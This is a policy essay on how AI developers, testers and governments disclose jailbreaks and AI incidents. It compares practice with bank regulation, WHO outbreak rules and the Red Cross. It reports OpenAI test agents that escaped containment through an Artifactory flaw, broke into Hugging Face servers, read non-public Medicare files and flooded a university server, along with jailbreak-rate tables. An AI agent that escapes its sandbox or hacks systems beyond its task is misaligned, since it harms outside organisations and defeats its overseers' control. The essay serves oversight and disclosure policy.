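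*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government routinely check reported jailbreaks. The National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak along with variations, and try it on other companies' models. They would then rate its severity and decide how much they could safely tell the public.

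Testing a jailbreak on other models matters because finding one in a rival's model is weak evidence by itself. CNAS notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. A competitor would need to show that the rival's model was unusually easy to jailbreak, or unusually dangerous once jailbroken.

Government testers don't compete with AI companies, but they may not be neutral towards all of them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5. A laboratory outside government would avoid this problem, and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has shown how one can compare different companies' models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the group collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them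 into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. It ran them all against four leading models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
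| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If OpenAI or Anthropic had published this table, readers would have had good reason to suspect the choice of attacks. FAR.AI applied the same attacks to every model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some of the successful ones used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. This search failed against the two strongest models, which does not show that they are secure. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not have counted because it was too narrow.

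Independent testers can have commercial interests too. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December. It pays for these public tests itself, keeps editorial control, and publishes the results for others to examine, along with a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also evaluates models privately for AI developers, and it built 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan disclosed these ties, so readers can take them into account.

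A competitor could likewise state what it has invested in the other developer, which of its own products would benefit, whether an official asked for the test, and how its own model did on it. Disclosing its own model's results would probably help most. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it reported that two of them did at least as well overall as its own, which made its criticism of OpenAI's other models easier to believe.

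### Grading the Amazon jailbreak

Even when everyone accepts that a jailbreak works, a warner can call it a catastrophe and the developer can call it trivial. Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale in June 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the warner and the warned developer in the Fable 5 case were both involved. The July draft has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Applied to the published facts of Amazon's report, its four ratings come out roughly as follows:

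| Rating | What is known | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique found flaws in at least four programs but unblocked only one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", but the model wrote exploit code for only one flaw | Uncertain |
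| Discoverability | The technique was simple, and an outside expert described it publicly within days | High |

The first rating is zero, so the scoring stops there and the Amazon report gets a 0 overall. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, reached a similar view without using a scale. GeekWire reports that he said the findings were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

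This score of zero deserves limited weight because Anthropic ran the comparison that produced it and helped write the scale after it already knew about the case. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but also thought Anthropic was trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The officials feared that a skilled attacker might get further with the same technique, but that fear would count only if someone showed it was justified.

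However, the main criterion has independent support. CNAS published its own four-part scale four days before Anthropic announced the first version of its criteria. The CNAS scale also rates a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. Unlike Anthropic's criteria, it includes whether the technique keeps working over a long conversation or while the model carries out a task by itself, which matters a good deal for hacking.

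Under the July draft, graders can raise a jailbreak's level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. This caution is sensible for a company deciding how fast to respond. In a dispute between competitors, however, an interested party could argue after scoring over whether the level should be raised.

The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework's four parts are nearly the same as Anthropic's, and each is scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain still matters most. It scores 3 if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without any safeguards, and 0 if existing tools would do as well. A zero means that ordinary security practices can deal with the problem, not that the developer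 should ignore it.

Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. A finished version would let a competitor make a precise claim, such as a score of 3 for capability gain, that anyone with the evidence and access to other models could disprove. But the framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it would not help an official judge a competitor's complaint that a model assists with biological weapons, or that its developer skipped the tests.

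## When silence leaves other people exposed

Keeping a warning private protects people when somebody is fixing the problem and an announcement would mainly help attackers. If nobody is working on a fix, or if the people at risk could defend themselves if warned, secrecy mostly protects the developer from embarrassment or the official who received the warning from having to explain inaction. Outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart.

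In two separate incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and got into a statistics website run by the Australian government. Hugging Face told the public within days, before it knew who had attacked it, but the Australian government heard nothing for almost three months. In both cases, only one organisation knew something that other people needed to know, although neither case began with one developer warning about another.

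### Hugging Face did not know whom to warn

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and tried to keep them off the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to a technical report OpenAI later published, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

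Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and went to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but said it did not know which model had powered the system. It advised users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let programs log in to an account) and review recent activity.

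Hugging Face could not warn the developer privately because it did not know who the developer was. OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking its internal systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

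Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, though the stolen credentials might have led OpenAI to Hugging Face without the notice. Publication also let users change their tokens, and in August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) cited "facts already in the public record" when they asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Attackers gained little because Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability before describing it.

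OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that installation offline and reported a flaw to the program's maker the next day. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

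OpenAI could report the Artifactory flaw within a day because software security has an established custom for reporting flaws, but there was no similar custom for telling outsiders that AI agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI's investigation found that its agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. If OpenAI had noticed this at the time and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens and watched for more agents. It would still not have known about the weaknesses in its servers that the agents discovered only in July.

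### Ninety-six days in Australia

In June another OpenAI agent was looking for figures on government spending on medicines. When it could not get them from the public pages of Australia's Medicare statistics service, it found a way to read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports the meeting on 1 September, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* gives the date the minister learned of the breach.

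| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the statistics service |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach while reviewing old tests |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
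| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real |
| 17 September | The responsible minister learns of the breach |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public |

The announcement came 96 days after the breach. OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling the government, and the last 13 passed after the email arrived. The longest delay was a failure of monitoring, so a duty to report known incidents would not have shortened it.

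The 29 days are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Waiting for the facts makes sense before a public accusation, because a mistake could ruin someone's reputation. There is much less reason to wait before warning a website's owner about a possible security flaw, because a mistake would only lead the owner to do some unnecessary checking.

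Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI sent the email. If the agency had been told on 12 August, it could probably have confirmed the flaw by 17 August, fixed it and checked whether anyone else had used it. Instead, anyone who found the flaw could have used it for roughly another month. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it, so being more watchful during that month might not have protected the agency.

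OpenAI also chose a poor address, an inbox for tips from the public that staff checked once a day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. A call to the national cybersecurity authorities would have reached people who could alert several agencies at once, which mattered because OpenAI's agents had visited other Australian sites too. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* mentions a Victorian health reporting system whose access key was exposed online.

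The government was slow as well. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Services Australia did not ask it for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The 13 days probably did the public little harm, since the exposed data were not about individuals and the agency was already securing the site. The delay inside the government was more serious, because for nine days the officials responsible for protecting other agencies did not know what to look for.

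Some researchers doubt that the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the website's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. But OpenAI wrote in its email that the model went further, making the server carry out instructions and creating a small test file on it. Either way, the site exposed material that its owner thought was private, and only OpenAI knew it was exposed.

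### Private notices can hide a pattern

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Each could then repair its own systems, but an organisation that hears only about its own case may treat it as an isolated accident. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, identified several attempts that OpenAI had not made public. In one, in May, an agent failed to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and then flooded the university's server with requests. If those attempts had become public in May, other websites would have had some reason to prepare.

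After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI discussed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. When California sued OpenAI in November, the complaint mentioned at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unknown to the public, according to Inc. Russia.

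The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when. EU law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the gravest ones. Without the date, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its deadline or how long officials, too, had kept quiet about the incident.

### How publicity changed bank regulators

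US banking offers some evidence on how officials behave when the public can't see what they do. Until 1989, regulators generally kept their enforcement orders confidential. An order could require a bank to raise more capital, stop a risky kind of lending or remove a manager. That August, Congress responded to the collapse of hundreds of savings banks with a law that required regulators to publish their formal orders.

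*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares how regulators used orders before and after the orders became public. Once they were public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see. They intervened more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that they were thinking about how their decisions would look.

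A bank regulator may put off a hard decision if nobody will learn of the delay. If the bank later fails, however, people will ask why the regulator issued no order. An official who receives a confidential warning about an AI model is in a similar position to bank regulators before 1989. The person who gave the warning often cannot find out whether the official is working hard on the problem or ignoring it.

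Publicity had drawbacks. The orders became more complex and contained more standard legal wording, perhaps because regulators were now writing for critics as well as for the bank. Officials who relied on visible signs could also neglect problems that only an inspector can find. An AI regulator under the same pressure might pursue every missing safety report and pay less attention to a subtle result from its own confidential tests.

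After a bank received a public order, depositors with balances above the government's insurance limit withdrew some of their money, especially if the press covered the story. Banks under public orders also failed faster, even though their capital and loan quality improved. Closing a hopeless bank quickly saves money, but some of these banks might have recovered if their depositors had stayed. This danger is smaller in AI because a model does not become less safe when its customers leave, whereas a bank can fail because people expect it to.

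It is hard to say how much of the change in regulators' behaviour was due to publicity, because the same law strengthened their powers and the savings bank crisis gave them more bad banks to deal with. Kleymenova and Tomy tried to separate these influences. Neither the crisis nor the new powers obviously explains the difference between counties with many newspaper readers and those with few, but the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

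The law also lets a regulator delay publishing an order for a reasonable time if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten the bank's safety. The officials who restricted Claude Fable 5 and did not publish their evaluation faced no such requirement. A similar rule would let them keep a dangerous method secret but require them to record why and decide for how long.

### Going around a government that hides an outbreak

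Governments have often concealed outbreaks of disease, for fear of losing trade and tourism. China did so in the early months of SARS, a lung disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Two years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a new version of the International Health Regulations, which lets the organisation act on reports from people other than the government concerned. As they stood when COVID-19 appeared, Articles 9 to 11 set out these steps:

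1. The WHO may consider reports from any source, including journalists and doctors. A government that finds evidence of a risk in another country, such as an infected traveller, should tell the WHO within 24 hours if it can.
2. Before acting on an outside report, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. That government has 24 hours to give a first reply or acknowledge the request, and must share the information it has.
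3. The WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.
4. The WHO otherwise keeps what governments have told it from other countries until one of several conditions holds. For example, it has declared an international emergency, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or the affected country cannot control the outbreak.

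The WHO must consult the affected government before releasing such information but does not need its consent. It may also inform the public if other information about the outbreak is already circulating and people need an authoritative account.

AI has nothing comparable. A competitor that notices a dangerous model has no international body to tell, the developer has no deadline for answering, and no published conditions determine when the secrecy ends.

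The first weeks of COVID-19 were a hard test of the rules. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, along with a report from a disease-alert service. The next day the WHO asked China to verify the reports. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, and described 44 cases of unknown cause. The WHO informed other governments and published its first notice on 5 January.

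The public warning came less than a week after the rumour, which is quick compared with the AI incidents. But the warning was much less informative than it could have been. In its notice, the WHO repeated the Chinese investigators' view that there was no evidence of significant spread between people, and China did not publicly confirm such spread until 20 January. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it on 11 January. It also obtained recordings of WHO officials complaining privately about the lack of data while the organisation was praising China in public.

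The regulations let the WHO announce that something was wrong without China's permission, but not enter the country to collect evidence. WHO officials also feared they would lose the cooperation they had if they criticized China openly. A body that receives warnings about AI would have the same problem if it depended on the developer for information. It could test a public model without the developer's help, but not an internal model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

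The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, concluded that the regulations had held back a fast response. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. But the panel found that after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, many countries waited to see what would happen and wasted most of February. Earlier disclosure would therefore have helped only the governments that were prepared to act on it.

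### When the Red Cross speaks out

The International Committee of the Red Cross has unusually good reasons to keep quiet. Its staff visit prisoners of war and other detainees, and the authorities let them in partly because the staff report their findings confidentially. If the organization published every abuse it found, it would soon lose access to the people it wants to protect.

Its published doctrine, which appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2005, nevertheless sets out how it can escalate. It begins with confidential talks with the authorities responsible. If these fail, it can quietly ask others with influence, such as friendly governments, to intervene. It can then say publicly that its confidential talks are going badly, without revealing what they are about. It reserves the right to condemn violations publicly if all of these conditions hold:

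- The violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Its staff have witnessed them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Confidential approaches have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The Red Cross used this power in June 2007, when it condemned Myanmar's military government for forcing thousands of detainees to carry supplies for the army and for abusing civilians near the Thai border. It said repeated private approaches had failed. The government had already stopped it from visiting prisoners on its usual terms, so it had less access to lose by speaking publicly. The Red Cross did not resume prison visits until 2013, after the country had begun political reforms. There is little sign that the condemnation changed the army's behaviour.

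During 2003 the Red Cross told American and allied commanders in confidence about the mistreatment of prisoners in Iraq, but it did not speak publicly. The public learned of the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison from photographs in April 2004, and the *Wall Street Journal* published a leaked Red Cross report soon afterwards. The Red Cross objected to the leak and said that the authorities had acted on some of its private recommendations. But the photographs led to investigations and trials that its reports had not, so it is hard to believe that silence was still helping the prisoners by then.

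The doctrine sets no limit on how long confidential talks may go on before they count as a failure. An organisation that values its access can always find a reason for another private meeting. A disclosure deadline like those in software security would make such delays harder, though the Red Cross could not commit to one without risking access to prisoners it might still help.

A competitor depends much less on the goodwill of the developer it warns about, so it has less excuse for waiting. An outside laboratory that tests models under contract is more like the Red Cross. It might usefully copy the intermediate step by announcing that it reported a serious problem a month ago and has seen no response. That would put some pressure on the developer without helping attackers, but customers would have trouble deciding how to respond.

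### Announcing the danger and withholding the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Each company had found such weaknesses independently while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

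The National Security Agency had already issued a warning that week, and OpenAI and Anthropic said their discoveries had prompted it. The agency urged those responsible for national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity centre gave similar advice to organisations with valuable data and critical systems, and eight large AI companies called for a faster switch in an open letter, as 444.hu's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026) describes.

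Partial disclosure suits this case because a defence already exists. A bank can start replacing its old encryption without knowing how anyone would break it. Waiting would also do irreversible harm, since an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, someone else may well find them too.

The approach still gives defenders less detail than they would like. An organisation that runs thousands of systems wants to know which ones to replace first, and the companies did not say. Skilled attackers also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. Government specialists can examine the evidence, but most people have to trust what the companies and the agencies say.

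The companies were describing their own findings, and nobody had accused another developer. A company that called a rival's model dangerous without publishing the method would have to share the method with the rival, and preferably also with an independent laboratory that could publicly confirm or reject the claim.

A warner can also keep the method secret now and prove later what its original report said. It puts the full report through a hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When it later releases the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the text has not changed. This would stop a company from rewriting its accusation unnoticed after the event, but it would not show that the accusation was true.

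### Deciding when to end the silence

Anyone keeping a warning private can ask who could protect themselves if told, what attackers would gain from disclosure, whether the recipient is acting on the warning, and who can check the claim.

A little arithmetic shows how the answers to the first two questions interact. Suppose attackers who have found a flaw by themselves cause steady losses while it is secret. An announcement lets a share *s* of users protect themselves completely, but it multiplies the attacks on everyone else by *k*. The losses then change by a factor of (1 − *s*)*k*, so the announcement reduces them if:

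*s* > 1 − 1/*k*

If the warner announces only the danger, *k* might be 1.5, and the announcement helps if more than a third of users can protect themselves. Losses fall by 40% if 60% of users can, and rise by 20% if only 20% can. Publishing the method as well might raise *k* to 10, and the announcement would then help only if more than 90% of users could protect themselves. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefit users lose when they switch off a product. But it shows why announcing a danger can be right when publishing the method would be reckless.

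The owner of a vulnerable system should be told first, and immediately, because a private message gives attackers almost nothing and the owner may be able to remove the danger entirely. OpenAI's mistake in Australia was its delay in telling Services Australia. A press release was less urgent, since the public could have done little to protect itself in August.

How long silence will cause harm depends on whether the recipient is acting on the warning. A developer that will have a repair ready on Thursday deserves silence until then. If it has not replied, or has decided that the problem is not worth fixing, waiting may never lead to a repair. The warner can ask the developer or the official for a date and evidence of progress. An official who cannot share details could at least confirm that somebody has reproduced the finding and say when the next decision is due.

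The more harm a false alarm would do, the stronger the case for having a neutral tester confirm the finding before a public warning. That check should take only days, because a developer could use a longer one to prolong the secrecy.

Applied to the cases in this section and to two common kinds of complaint about another developer, the questions lead to different answers:

| Situation | Who could protect themselves | What attackers would gain | Is the recipient acting? | Who can check | Sensible course |
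|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Users, by replacing tokens | Little, once the hole was closed | No known developer to tell | Hugging Face's outside investigators | Tell the public at once |
| Medicare breach | The agency | Little from a private notice | Yes, once it read the email | The agency's security staff | Tell the agency at once, and the public after the repair |
| Weak encryption | Organisations able to switch | A great deal from the method | Yes | Government specialists | Announce the danger and withhold the method |
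| A rival's jailbreak that only the developer can block | Few users | A great deal from the method | Depends on the developer | A neutral laboratory | Tell the developer, with a deadline |
| A rival's missing safety tests | Customers and regulators | Very little | Depends on the developer | Anyone, if the developer publishes its tests | Ask the developer for a few days, then publish |

The answers can change within days. Other people may start using a jailbreak that only one researcher knew about, or a developer that promised a fix may miss its deadline. When the warner decides to stay silent, it should write down its answers and set a date to review them. If possible, it should also show them to someone with no stake in either company.
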